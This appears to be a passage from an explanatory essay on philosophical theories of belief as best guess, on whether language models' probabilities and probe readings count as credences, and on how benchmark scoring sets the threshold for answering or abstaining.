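Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, derive this pattern of guessing from two competing aims. A guesser wants to be right, which favours vague answers, but also wants to be informative, which favours specific ones. Dorst had earlier defended the Lockean thesis by scoring each belief separately for truth and error. In the new account, a person picks one answer to a question, and a true answer scores higher the more alternatives it rules out.

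If P is the probability of a guess and I is the share of complete answers that it rules out, its expected value is

P × J^I

J, which is at least 1, measures how much the guesser values detail. A false guess is worth nothing, however specific. If J is 1, detail adds no value, so the best guess is the answer most likely to be true. As J grows, specific answers gain more value than vague ones.

In their example, Latif has offers from four law schools. Past students with the same choice went to Yale 38 percent of the time, Harvard 30 percent, Stanford 20 percent and New York University (NYU) 12 percent. "Yale or Harvard" has a probability of 0.68 and rules out half of the schools. If J is 5, its expected value is 0.68 × 5^0.5, or about 1.52. The table gives the values for three levels of J:

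| Guess | Probability | Share ruled out | J = 2 | J = 5 | J = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | 0.38 | 3/4 | 0.64 | 1.27 | **2.45** |
| Yale or Harvard | 0.68 | 1/2 | 0.96 | **1.52** | 2.36 |
| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 0.88 | 1/4 | **1.05** | 1.32 | 1.64 |
| One of the four | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

"Yale" becomes the best guess once J exceeds about 10.25, even though it is probably false. "Not Yale" has a probability of 0.62 but is never the best guess, because "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" also rules out just one school and has a probability of 0.88. The same comparison excludes every guess that includes one school but leaves out a more probable one, so the formula yields nearly the same restrictions as Holguín's theory. Dorst and Mandelkern present their account as explaining why beliefs, if they are best guesses, have the features Holguín describes.

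The weak point is J, which Dorst and Mandelkern treat as part of a person's state of mind that can change from one question to the next. Each of the four guesses in the table is best for some value of J, so an observer who doesn't know J can't predict which one Latif's friends will make. Dorst and Mandelkern say they aim to explain the pattern of reasonable guesses, not to predict individual ones.

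### Ties and near-ties

The two theories disagree when answers are equally probable. Dorst and Mandelkern think it is fine to guess that a fair coin will land heads. Jovićević (2025), in *A semantics for weak, question-sensitive belief*, objects that nobody has a reason to believe heads over tails. He also directs the objection at Holguín, but Holguín's published definition already rules out "heads" because it requires each included answer to be strictly more probable than each excluded one.

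Jovićević proposes that, to be believed, an answer must be more probable than its rivals by a set factor, which is higher for more cautious people. He illustrates this with an urn of 45 blue, 30 green, 15 red and 10 yellow marbles. If the factor is 1, someone who draws a marble without looking believes that it is blue, because 0.45 exceeds 0.30. If the factor is 1.5, she does not believe this, because 0.45 is not more than 1.5 times 0.30. She instead believes the most probable pair, "blue or green", because its probability of 0.75 is more than 1.5 times the 0.45 of its closest permitted rival, "green or red".

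His second objection concerns near-ties. Suppose the probabilities are roughly 0.42 for blue, 0.25 each for green and red, and 0.08 for yellow. "Blue" seems a sensible guess, and so does "blue, green or red", but "blue or green" seems arbitrary because red is just as probable as green. Jovićević reports that Quillien and colleagues found in experiments that people guess this way. Under Dorst and Mandelkern's formula, however, "blue or green" ties with "blue or red" as the best guess whenever J is between about 3.6 and 6.5.

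Dorst and Mandelkern had noticed that guesses like "blue or green" sound odd. They suggest that people tend to choose a value of J that makes one guess stand out. "Blue or green" can't stand out when "blue or red" is equally good. They regard this as a tendency, not a rule, so they consider the guess unusual but not irrational.

Jovićević's own rule doesn't fully capture the pattern either. With these numbers, it selects "blue" at any factor below 1.68. At higher factors, "blue, green or red" also fails, because its probability, 0.92, is only about 1.59 times the 0.58 of "green, red or yellow". The person then believes only that the marble has one of the four colours.

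### A stronger kind of belief

Clarke's main reply to the defenders of weak belief is that even if "think" and "believe" refer to something weak, English has other expressions for belief that don't, such as "has concluded that", "is satisfied that", "holds that" and "maintains that". This reply doesn't depend on whether "I think" is a hedge. It makes sense to say that Tim thinks it's legal to turn right here but isn't satisfied that it is, or that he has concluded that he can turn right but isn't certain.

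These expressions seem to describe an attitude stronger than thinking something likely and weaker than certainty, which is where many epistemologists place belief. They also fail the negation test, since "Tim hasn't concluded that it's legal" doesn't mean he has concluded that it's illegal.

One could object that "concluded" adds something to belief, such as having weighed the evidence. Clarke accepts that the stronger attitude may be complex, but says it would still be an ordinary notion rather than one philosophers made up. His argument also allows for weak belief, since he thinks there are many ordinary notions of belief and denies only that guessing is the sole one.

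Clarke also distrusts the judgements about guesses themselves. He describes, partly from memory, a baseball podcast in which one host asked what would happen in a famous young player's first turn at bat. The other host listed the probability of each outcome and refused to go further. The first host guessed a walk, which wasn't the most probable outcome listed. Clarke can see why someone would think it's a mistake to go beyond the probabilities and guess. But if guessing is acceptable, he doesn't see why the guess has to be the most probable outcome.

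He adds that if the favourite were the only acceptable guess, bookmakers should be surprised when anyone bets on another horse. That comparison is weak because other horses usually pay more, so a person can bet on one for the payout while thinking that the favourite will win. The podcast is a better example because nobody had money at stake.

People often reason badly about probabilities, which is a further reason for caution. In one experiment, many participants rated a woman as more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Clarke thinks disputes about such results make it risky to treat everyday judgements about guesses as a guide to what is rational. Dorst and Mandelkern draw nearly the opposite lesson, suggesting that the participants were rating how good each description was as a guess, and that the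 longer description is less probable but more informative.

Clarke calls for experiments on how people make guesses and judge other people's. Such experiments could show whether most people consider "A" the only acceptable specific answer in the 48-ticket lottery, but not whether the attitude behind that answer is what philosophers mean by "belief" when they say that knowledge requires it.

### An answer at 0.42

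Suppose a quiz contestant is considering which of four cities is the capital of Australia. Her credences are 0.42 for Canberra, 0.31 for Sydney, 0.15 for Melbourne and 0.12 for Perth.

| View | What she may believe |
|---|---|
| Holguín | Canberra, or a less specific cogent answer such as "Canberra or Sydney" |
| Dorst and Mandelkern | Canberra if J is above about 9.1, otherwise something less specific |
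| Jovićević | Canberra if the required factor is below about 1.35 |
| Clarke's stronger notion | Not Canberra, because she isn't entitled to assert it |
| Majority criterion | No single city |

On the first three views, whether she can believe that the capital is Canberra depends on more than the 0.42 she gives it. She couldn't believe it if Sydney had 0.45 and the other two cities shared the rest. If the question were "Is it Canberra?", her best guess would be "no", at 58 percent to 42. On Clarke's view and under the majority criterion, neither change would matter, because 0.42 is already too low.

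Holguín wouldn't say the contestant knows the capital, even if she believes it is Canberra. One of his reasons for calling belief weak is that people can sensibly say "I think it will rain, but I don't know that it will". If belief is weak, an answer she gives a probability of 0.42 can meet the belief condition in the traditional analysis of knowledge. The harder condition to meet is then having good enough grounds, and her case for Canberra doesn't meet it just by being slightly stronger than her case for Sydney.

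## Are a model's output probabilities degrees of belief?

The quiz contestant's 0.42 was her credence that Canberra is the capital of Australia, while the model's 0.42 in the first section was the probability that the token "Canberra" comes next in a text. Philosophers who argue about thresholds and best guesses are discussing credences in propositions, which can be true or false, unlike a token on its own. Before we can use either criterion to determine what a model believes, we need to explain how to get from token probabilities to credences.

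### What a token probability measures

In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, and its probabilities come to resemble how often each continuation occurs. If "Bats are" appears 100 times in that text, followed 60 times by "blind" and 40 times by "sighted", a model that learns these frequencies perfectly gives "blind" a probability of 0.60. The false answer then ranks first with more than 50 percent, and the model has done exactly what the training rewarded.

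A token can become more probable because the claim it completes is false. After "It is a myth that bats are", the word "blind" should have a very high probability, since people write that sentence to correct the mistake. If a model gives "blind" a probability of 0.60 after "Bats are" and 0.95 after the longer opening, the difference comes from the surrounding words and doesn't show whether the model believes bats are blind.

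In *Are language models rational?*, the philosopher Thomas Hofweber and three computer scientists conclude that a model with only pre-training generally has no beliefs, even if its internal states represent the world. They argue that truth is the standard of correctness for belief. A false belief is defective even if it is useful, whereas it is not a mistake to imagine something false, such as being the head chef at a French restaurant. A pre-trained model's internal states work properly whenever they help to predict text, so a simple but inaccurate picture of the world would serve the model's purpose better than an accurate one if it predicted the text better.

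Most models in use have had further training. Typically, people rate the model's answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more of the highly rated ones. If the raters reward truthfulness, the paper argues, truth can become part of the purpose of the model's internal states, which makes those states beliefs. Connecting the model to a camera or training it on text chosen for being true might have the same effect. The paper acknowledges that raters can reward only what they believe is true. A rater who shares the misconception about bats would push the 0.60 even higher.

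Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give less weight to the training objective, because they think a system can track the truth as a means to some other goal. Evolution, for example, favoured humans who left more descendants, and as a by-product we track the truth in at least some areas. Herrmann and Levinstein are responding to the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who wrote that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because all it does is predict sequences.

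This reply works better against Shanahan than against the argument about standards of correctness, which is compatible with a pre-trained model representing the world accurately. But the comparison with evolution still raises a problem for that argument, because if a state can't be a belief when its accuracy merely serves another goal, human beliefs might not qualify either. A defender of the argument could reply that tracking the truth became the function of our beliefs because it helped our ancestors survive. But then a pre-trained model's internal states might have acquired the same function because accuracy helped with prediction.

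### From "Yes" to a credence

One way to get a probability for a whole claim is to turn it into a yes-or-no question. Suppose a user asks "Is it the case that Canberra is the capital of Australia?" and the model gives these invented probabilities to its possible replies:

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| Yes | 0.34 |
| "Sure" and other ways of agreeing | 0.08 |
| No | 0.26 |
| "Never" and other ways of disagreeing | 0.04 |
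| "Perhaps" or "unsure" | 0.18 |
| everything else | 0.10 |

Keeling and Street consider several rules for reading a credence from such a list. The simplest takes the probability of "Yes", here 0.34, but ignores "Sure", which means the same. Their additive principle sums the probabilities of "Yes" and its equivalents, which gives 0.42. They reject this rule too, because a model always gives some probability to irrelevant replies such as "triangle", so the totals for agreement and disagreement don't add up to 1.

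The Minimal Assent Connection, which *Are language models rational?* proposes, deals with irrelevant replies by leaving them out:

credence = assent / (assent + dissent)

Assent is the total probability of all the ways of agreeing, and dissent is the total for all the ways of disagreeing. In the example, the credence is 0.42/0.72, or about 0.58. An approximation that uses only "Yes" and "No" gives 0.34/0.60, or about 0.57. So Canberra fails the majority criterion under the additive principle but passes it under the Minimal Assent Connection, although the model's output is the same. The paper divides in this way because a model may avoid the question for reasons unrelated to what it believes, for instance by replying that it can't discuss such matters, and under the additive principle every evasive reply lowers the credence.

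Keeling and Street reject a rule with this formula. Unlike "triangle", "perhaps" and "unsure" express an attitude towards the claim. If "Yes" counts because of its meaning, it seems arbitrary to exclude "perhaps". Adding those replies to the denominator in the example gives 0.42/0.90, or about 0.47, which puts Canberra below 50 percent. Counting each as half a "Yes" raises the result to about 0.57. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to choose a rule, because a word's probability and the confidence it expresses are on separate scales. They ask how anyone would combine a 70 percent probability of "Yes" with a 12 percent probability of "probably".

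The Minimal Assent Connection deliberately excludes expressions of confidence. On this account, "I am quite sure that p" contains an assent to p and a comment on the speaker's own confidence, and only the assent helps to define the speaker's credence. What a model says about its confidence ought to match its credence, and researchers can check whether it does only if those statements aren't part of how the credence is defined. That is a good reason to exclude "I am quite sure". Keeling and Street's objection still applies to "perhaps", though, because "perhaps" contains no assent that could be separated from the comment.

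They also point out that a model can give different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", although the questions mean the same thing. Any rule that relies on one wording needs a reason to prefer it. A researcher could average over many wordings, but the result would depend on which ones she included.

In the first section, at most one answer could meet the majority criterion, because all the answers shared one list of probabilities. The Minimal Assent Connection removes that guarantee by using a separate question for each claim. A model that tends to agree with whatever it reads could then have a credence of 0.58 in Canberra and 0.55 in Sydney, and the researcher would have to rescale the numbers or conclude that the model's credences conflict.

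Researchers can also ask the model for its confidence level, or ask the same question many times and count the answers. Keeling and Street distrust a single reported number because the program draws it at random from several that the model might have given. Counting avoids that problem, but the sampling method can distort the counts. A common method called top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a limit p. In the original Canberra distribution, "Canberra" has a probability of 0.42, so with a limit of 0.4 it would be the only token in the set. The model would then answer "Canberra" every time and look completely certain. Keeling and Street therefore recommend sampling from the full distribution, but even then they know of no mechanism that would make the frequencies match the model's credences.

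### Do the numbers obey the rules of probability?

If we can derive a model's credences from its outputs, we can ask whether those credences are coherent. A rational person's credences in a claim and its negation should add up to 1. The Minimal Assent Connection doesn't require this, because it is meant to measure a model's credences whether or not they are rational.

The philosopher James Joyce gave an argument for this rule in 1998 that relies only on accuracy. One standard measure of inaccuracy, the Brier score, takes the difference between each credence and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one), squares it and adds up the results. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 that bats are blind and also 0.6 that they aren't. One claim is true and the other false, so its score is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 either way. Credences of 0.5 in each would score 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, so they would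 be more accurate whether or not bats are blind. Joyce proved that whenever credences break the rules of probability, some other set of credences is more accurate whatever the truth turns out to be.

The argument applies only to something that aims at accuracy, so *Are language models rational?* exempts models with only pre-training. Their training text contradicts itself, and a model that learned it well might give both a claim and its negation more than 50 percent. The rule does apply to models that developers have trained to be truthful, but those models also learned from the same text. If one of them contradicts itself, it is hard to tell whether it reasoned badly or learned the text well.

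To separate the two explanations, Hase and colleagues trained a new language model on partly artificial text with a controlled amount of inconsistency. According to the summary in *Are language models rational?*, the model's probabilities tracked how inconsistent the text was. The paper takes this as mostly supporting the idea that rules of rationality affect models.

They also looked at how beliefs change. In Bayesian updating, a person who learns something adopts the credences she previously had on the assumption that it was true. Suppose the quiz contestant, with credences of 0.42 in Canberra and 0.31 in Sydney, learns that the capital isn't Canberra. Her credence in Sydney should rise to 0.31/0.58, or about 0.53. Existing methods of changing what a model believes fell far short of Bayesian updating.

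That result mainly concerns changes that researchers impose on a model from outside, and is less informative about how a model responds to evidence in a conversation. *Are language models rational?* expresses doubt that Bayesian updating applies to current models at all, because it is unclear what would count as their evidence. Smolin and Wilder cite studies from 2024 and 2026 in which the probabilities that models stated broke the rules in other ways. But they note that people's stated probabilities do too, and we don't usually conclude that people have no beliefs.

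### Four conditions for a belief inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking for beliefs inside the model instead of in its output. Researchers can find out which of two claims a person considers more likely by asking the person to bet a dollar on one of them. A model can't receive the dollar, and nobody knows whether it would care about winning. But researchers can inspect every number a model computes, and they have no comparable access to a brain.

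Their main tool is a probe, a separate program that receives some of the vectors a model computes as it reads a sentence. The probe doesn't see the sentence itself and has to work out from the vectors whether the model believes it. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to using a brain scan to tell whether someone believes a claim. A probe produces an answer whether or not there is a belief to find, so they propose four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

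| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right about settled facts that the model should know |
| Coherence | It is consistent, works for combinations of claims, and stays the same when the wording changes |
| Uniformity | The same representation, read in the same way, works for different subjects |
| Use | The model relies on it when producing its output |

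Accuracy is on the list because true beliefs are supposed to explain why a model performs well. But a probe can be accurate for the wrong reasons. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones, but their data contained no negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent. The probes had apparently detected something that was only correlated with truth in the original sentences.

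A probe's consistency isn't enough to show that it detects the model's beliefs. A probe that detected whether most Westerners believe a claim could be about as consistent as one that detected whether the model believes it. It could also be fairly accurate, since most Westerners are right about most settled facts. The two probes would differ on popular misconceptions, which are false but likely to appear in text.

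Output probabilities do badly on coherence, because the probability of "blind" depends heavily on the words around it. They also fall short on use, even though they determine what the model writes. Herrmann and Levinstein want a representation of truth that the model combines with other information to decide on its output, and a token's probability is the result of that process. It already includes everything else that affects the choice of words, such as the tone of the conversation and the expected format. A belief that Canberra is the capital might help to explain the 0.42, but it can't be the same thing.

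### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder's test, introduced in the first section, uses the model's behaviour as evidence. It treats each answer as a noisy sign of one hidden number between 0 and 1, rather than treating any single answer as the model's belief.

They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical cases, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the game Werewolf, where some players secretly work against the others, it read a partial transcript and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the scientific cases, it read the materials from a survey experiment and predicted which of two conditions would produce a higher average result.

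Each case came with 16 prompts. One asked for a numerical probability and two asked the model to choose a level of likelihood from five options. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One decision prompt gave no further guidance, and the remaining 12 presented four decision problems in three ways each:

- as a minimum probability, for example "screen if the probability is at least 10 percent"
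- as a bet that gains nine points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if not
- as a choice in which missing a sick patient costs nine times as much as screening a healthy one

These three versions require the same decision from someone who wants the best average result. If p is the probability of disease, the bet gains 9p − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above 10 percent. The four problems had thresholds of 5, 10, 20 and 33.3 percent.

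The statistical model that links the hidden number z to a decision is simple:

log-odds of acting = a + b × log-odds of z

The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so they are zero when p is one half. The researchers estimate a and b separately for each decision prompt. The value of z at which the model is equally likely to act or not is its threshold, and b determines how sharply its behaviour changes there. For a threshold of 20 percent, the formula gives these chances of acting:

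| | z = 0.15 | z = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| b = 1 | 41% | 63% |
| b = 8 | 6% | 99% |

With the higher value of b, the model nearly always acts when z is clearly above its threshold and rarely acts when z is clearly below it. Weaker models' decisions depended only loosely on z, and decisions came closer to a sharp threshold as models got stronger.

After fitting the formulas on one set of cases, the researchers tested them on new ones. They estimated z from a model's likelihood judgements to predict its decisions, and from its decisions to predict its likelihood judgements. For the most capable models, the predictions put two cases in the right order 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and accounted for 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the answers. Neither a second hidden number nor more flexible formulas noticeably improved the predictions. For the strongest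 models, the predictions also remained good when the researchers fitted the formulas on two domains and tested them on the third.

For the best models, one numerical estimate gave over 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other answers together. The weaker models often applied the scale inconsistently. Many had a higher threshold for accepting a bet than for making the same decision in another form. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models may still have degrees of belief without holding them directly as probabilities.

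The belief also depends partly on what the model has just written. In a further experiment, two of the models wrote five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, and were asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. The same model can therefore reach different degrees of belief from the same facts in different conversations, so it may not have a single degree of belief about a case.

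This is better evidence for credences than a few consistent answers, because one number predicts several kinds of response and the method carries over to new subjects. However, the number comes from complete replies that follow written reasoning, not from token probabilities. The evidence supports the idea that a capable model behaves as if it had a credence about the patient, but it doesn't show that the probability of an answer's first token is that credence.

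The sharp thresholds don't support the majority criterion either, because they are thresholds for acting, and most depend on the costs stated in the prompt. A model that recommends screening at 12 percent needn't believe that the patient is ill, just as someone who buys fire insurance needn't believe that her house will burn down. The study also doesn't distinguish the two criteria, which agree when a case has only two possible states, as every case here does. Asking which of seven Werewolf players was the most suspicious would be a better test.

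A sceptic could add that a simple risk calculator would pass. If a spreadsheet computed a patient's risk of kidney disease and compared it with a threshold the user entered, one number would predict all its decisions, but few people would say the spreadsheet believed anything. Smolin and Wilder, however, claim only that the concept is useful for predicting behaviour, and their results support that for the stronger models.

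### Reading belief from internal states

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) applied a probe to 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They used statements about the locations of cities, the uses of drugs and the definitions of words. Some statements were true and some were false. Others, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", used made-up names to represent claims on which a model should suspend judgement.

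For each statement, the probe gives probabilities to three labels, True, False and Neither. The researchers count the statement as a belief of the model if True ranks first, as a disbelief if False ranks first, and as suspended judgement if Neither ranks first. This is the top-rank criterion with three options, so a statement can in principle count as a belief when the probability of True is barely above one third.

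The lowest probability that counted as a belief ranged from 0.357 to 0.557 across the 36 combinations of model and domain, and it was below one half in 20 of them. The 0.357 came from one of the Mistral models on medical statements. The other two labels shared the remaining 0.643, so True was at most about 1.11 times as probable as the likelier of them. Under Jovićević's rule, someone even slightly cautious wouldn't count that as a belief.

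Requiring a majority would have moved some statements out of the belief category in more than half of the combinations, so the choice of criterion matters. But these numbers don't show that models have beliefs below 50 percent, because the researchers decided in advance to count the top label as a belief.

Dies and colleagues use the lowest probability among a model's beliefs as its threshold, but the threshold doesn't determine which statements are beliefs. With a threshold of 0.357, a statement with probabilities of 0.40 for True and 0.45 for False is above the threshold but counts as a disbelief. Likewise, of the two people with different forecasts for the horse race, the one with more confidence in horse A was the one who couldn't believe it would win.

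The threshold is for measuring stability. Following Leitgeb's idea that a belief should survive compatible information, the researchers ask how often a belief stays above the threshold when the model also considers something else it doesn't reject. Their measure is

stability of P = share of non-rejected statements x for which Pr(P given x) exceeds the threshold

The statements the model does not reject are its other beliefs and the statements on which it suspends judgement. Suppose a model gives "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" the same probability, but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its belief about Oslo would then be less secure than its belief about Paris.

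To estimate the probability of P given x, the researchers wrote sentences of the form "Given x, P." and trained a second probe on the model's internal response to them. Llama-3.1-70B had 628 beliefs about cities among 1,212 non-rejected statements, and pairing each belief with every other non-rejected statement gave 760,508 pairs. A belief with a stability of 0.88 stays above the threshold in 88 percent of its pairs.

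| | Cities | Drugs | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical average stability | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Variation in stability that a belief's own probability predicts | 46% | 39% | 47% |
| Typical adjustment needed for coherence, in percentage points | 1.5 | 5.2 | 6.2 |

The figures are medians across the 12 models. A belief's probability explains less than half of the variation in its stability. Part of the rest is systematic, because the same statements tended to be unusually stable or unstable for their probability in different models. The correlations between models were modest, with medians of 0.23 to 0.31, but 99 percent of them were positive. Dies and colleagues note that this agreement could come from the statements or the probe that the models shared, as well as from the models themselves.

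To test coherence, the researchers checked whether the probabilities for P, x and "Given x, P" could all come from one consistent set of probabilities. In every combination of model and domain, at most 0.21 percent of the pairs passed exactly. The violations were usually small (see the last row of the table), but even small ones can affect the stability scores. If the threshold is 0.50 and a belief has a conditional probability of 0.52, an adjustment of 5 percentage points could change whether it counts as surviving.

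The researchers then checked whether stability predicted behaviour. They paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, asked the model whether each was true, and challenged its answer three times with remarks such as "I'm not convinced." After each challenge, they measured how far the probability of the original answer had moved. The less stable belief moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations, but the typical difference was only 1 to 3 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval was entirely above zero in 11 combinations and entirely below zero in one. So stability probably helps predict how a model responds to pressure, but the effect is weak and uncertain for most individual models.

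### What the probe does and doesn't show

Dies and colleagues trained their probe on statements that people had labelled, then adjusted its scores to work as probabilities of those labels. A score of 0.42 for True means roughly that 42 percent of statements that produce similar patterns inside the model are true. The score is different from a token probability and, as the researchers say explicitly, from the model's own credence.

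It does show that the model's internal states contain information about which statements are true. But information can be present without belief. *Are language models rational?* gives the example of tracks in the snow, which carry information about which animals have passed even though snow has no beliefs. Since the made-up statements all contained unfamiliar names, the label Neither may also reflect unfamiliarity, which is different from suspended judgement. A person can suspend judgement about whether the number of stars is even while understanding every word of the question.

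The evidence has gaps on two of Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions, uniformity and use. The probe learned to be accurate from labelled examples, and the coherence results are fairly good. Uniformity remains open because Dies and colleagues trained a separate probe for each domain, often on a different layer of the model. For Llama-3.1-70B, they used layer 34 of 80 for cities and drugs but layer 17 for words. The challenge experiment found a correlation between the probe's readings and the model's behaviour, but this doesn't establish that the model uses what the probe detects.

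The results also raise a difficulty for the view that pre-trained models have no beliefs. When Dies and colleagues repeated their analysis on versions of the 12 models that had only been pre-trained, they found much the same differences between domains. If only later training creates beliefs, the probe must be detecting something that existed before the beliefs did. Someone who holds that view could reply that later training leaves the information unchanged but gives it a new purpose, which no probe could detect.

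In 2024, Keeling and Street interpreted researchers who attribute credences to models as claiming that models have real mental states, of the same kind people have, that help cause their behaviour. Probes could already predict whether claims were true, but Keeling and Street pointed out that such a probe might be detecting something other than belief. It would also succeed if a model had desires about various claims and happened to want the true ones more strongly. They added that even a belief-like state might be all-or-nothing, without degrees of confidence.

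The 2026 studies reduce that last doubt, since a graded quantity predicts what capable models do and a probe can read graded support from inside smaller ones. But Smolin and Wilder didn't look inside their models, and Dies and colleagues didn't change the internal states they measured. Researchers can do both by altering a model's internal vectors and observing how its answers change. Suppose they found a state that represented a patient's risk of kidney disease and altered it to represent a higher risk. If the model's stated probability, bets and screening decisions all changed as the formula predicts, there would be much better reason to call that state a credence than to call any token's probability one. A philosopher who thinks belief must have truth as its purpose would still want to know how the state acquired that purpose.

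## Does the right threshold depend on whether the model may decline to answer?

A quiz contestant who must name a city should name the one she thinks most likely, however unsure she is. If she may pass, she must also decide whether her best guess is likely enough to give. A language model that may reply "I don't know", which researchers call abstention, needs a rule for the same decision. How probable an answer should be before the model gives it depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

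### When a guess pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs c points and abstention earns nothing. An answer with a probability p of being right then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p)c

points. This is more than zero when p is greater than c/(1 + c). Dorst's accuracy argument for belief thresholds uses the same arithmetic, but his points are for believing something, and these are for saying it.

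Take the original Canberra distribution, and assume for now that each answer's probability is its real chance of being right:

| Cost of a wrong answer | Answer if p is above | Average score for "Canberra" (0.42) | Average score for "Sydney" (0.31) | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.31 | say "Canberra" |
| 1/3 | 25% | 0.23 | 0.08 | say "Canberra" |
| 1 | 50% | −0.16 | −0.38 | decline |
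| 3 | 75% | −1.32 | −1.76 | decline |

"Canberra" has a higher average score than "Sydney" in every row, because the average score always rises with p. The model should therefore pick its candidate by ranking and use the threshold only to decide whether to give it. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so the model should always give its top-ranked answer. At a probability of 0.42, giving "Canberra" is better than declining as long as the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 0.42/0.58, or about 0.72 points.

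The engineer C. K. Chow proved a general version of this rule in 1970, for machines that sort patterns, such as printed characters, into classes. The machine can also reject a pattern, for example by leaving it for a person to read. Under Chow's rule, it rejects the pattern if the most probable class has a probability below a fixed level, and otherwise picks that class. If the probabilities are right, no other rule makes fewer errors while rejecting the same share of patterns.

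A model that may decline to answer needs both a ranking of the possible answers and a minimum probability for giving the top one. That minimum is 50 percent only if the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one.

### The threshold behind each scoring scheme

Every scoring scheme implies a threshold, even if nobody states it:

| Scoring scheme | Cost of a wrong answer | Answer if p is above | Canberra at 0.42 |
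|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 0 | 0 | answer |
| Exam with k options | 1/(k − 1) | 1/k | answer, with three or more options |
| Penalty equal to the reward | 1 | 50% | decline |
| Stated target t | t/(1 − t) | t | decline if t is above 42% |
| F-score | not fixed | half the current score | answer, unless the score is above 84% |

On an exam with five options per question and a quarter-point penalty for wrong answers, random guessing scores an average of 1/5 − (4/5 × 1/4) = 0 points per question. But the most probable of five options always has a probability of at least 1/5, so a candidate never loses on average by giving her best guess, and she gains if she can rule out at least one option. This kind of exam therefore still rewards the top-rank policy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists several exams that have penalised wrong answers, including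 India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

The F-score needs a short derivation. It is the main score for SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, define it as the harmonic mean of two shares, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly and the share of its attempted answers that are correct. If the model gets R questions right and W wrong and leaves N unanswered, this works out as

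F = 2R / (2R + 2W + N)

If the model answers one more of the questions it had left blank, N falls by 1 and either R or W rises by 1, so the denominator, D, rises by 1. The numerator rises by 2 if the answer is right and stays the same if it is wrong, so it rises by 2p on average. The new average score, (2R + 2p)/(D + 1), is higher than 2R/D exactly when p is greater than R/D, which is half of F.

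For example, a model with 30 right answers, 30 wrong ones and 40 blanks has an F-score of 37.5 percent. It gains on average by answering any further question on which it has more than about a 19 percent chance of being right. This threshold reaches 50 percent only for a model with a perfect score. Wei and colleagues therefore understate the problem when they warn, correctly, that the F-score encourages a model to guess whenever it is at least 50 percent sure.

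In their study, GPT-4o had an F-score of 38.4 percent, so its threshold was about 19 percent. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, removed faulty and repetitive questions to make a set of 1,000. The best model on that set, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an F-score of 55.6 percent, so its threshold was about 28 percent. An answer with a probability of 0.42, like Canberra, would still be well worth giving.

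### Why models guess

According to Kalai and colleagues, models keep guessing largely because most benchmarks reward it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale but may still score "I don't know" lower than a fair reply that contains invented facts.

When a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none, even an unlikely guess scores better on average than declining to answer. A model with no information about someone's birthday would average 1/365 of a point by guessing a date and nothing by declining. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, requesting a date only if the model knew it, and got three different wrong dates.

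"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces factual errors to pre-training. It considers using a language model to sort a list of statements, half of them valid and half random errors. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. The paper proves that a model generates errors at a rate at least about twice the rate at which it missorts statements, if possible errors far outnumber valid statements and the model is roughly calibrated. A model can't tell a right birthday from a wrong one if the date never appeared in its training text, so it sorts such birthdays badly and also invents dates. Even with error-free training text, if a fifth of the birthdays in it appear only once, a pre-trained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

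Later training can prevent these errors by teaching a model to decline. Kalai and colleagues describe an extreme case, a system that answers from a fixed database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". It never invents anything, although it would be a very poor predictor of ordinary text. But developers choose data and training methods partly by benchmark scores, and a method that makes a model more cautious can lower its accuracy. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong, yet its accuracy was slightly higher than that of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which declined often and made far fewer errors.

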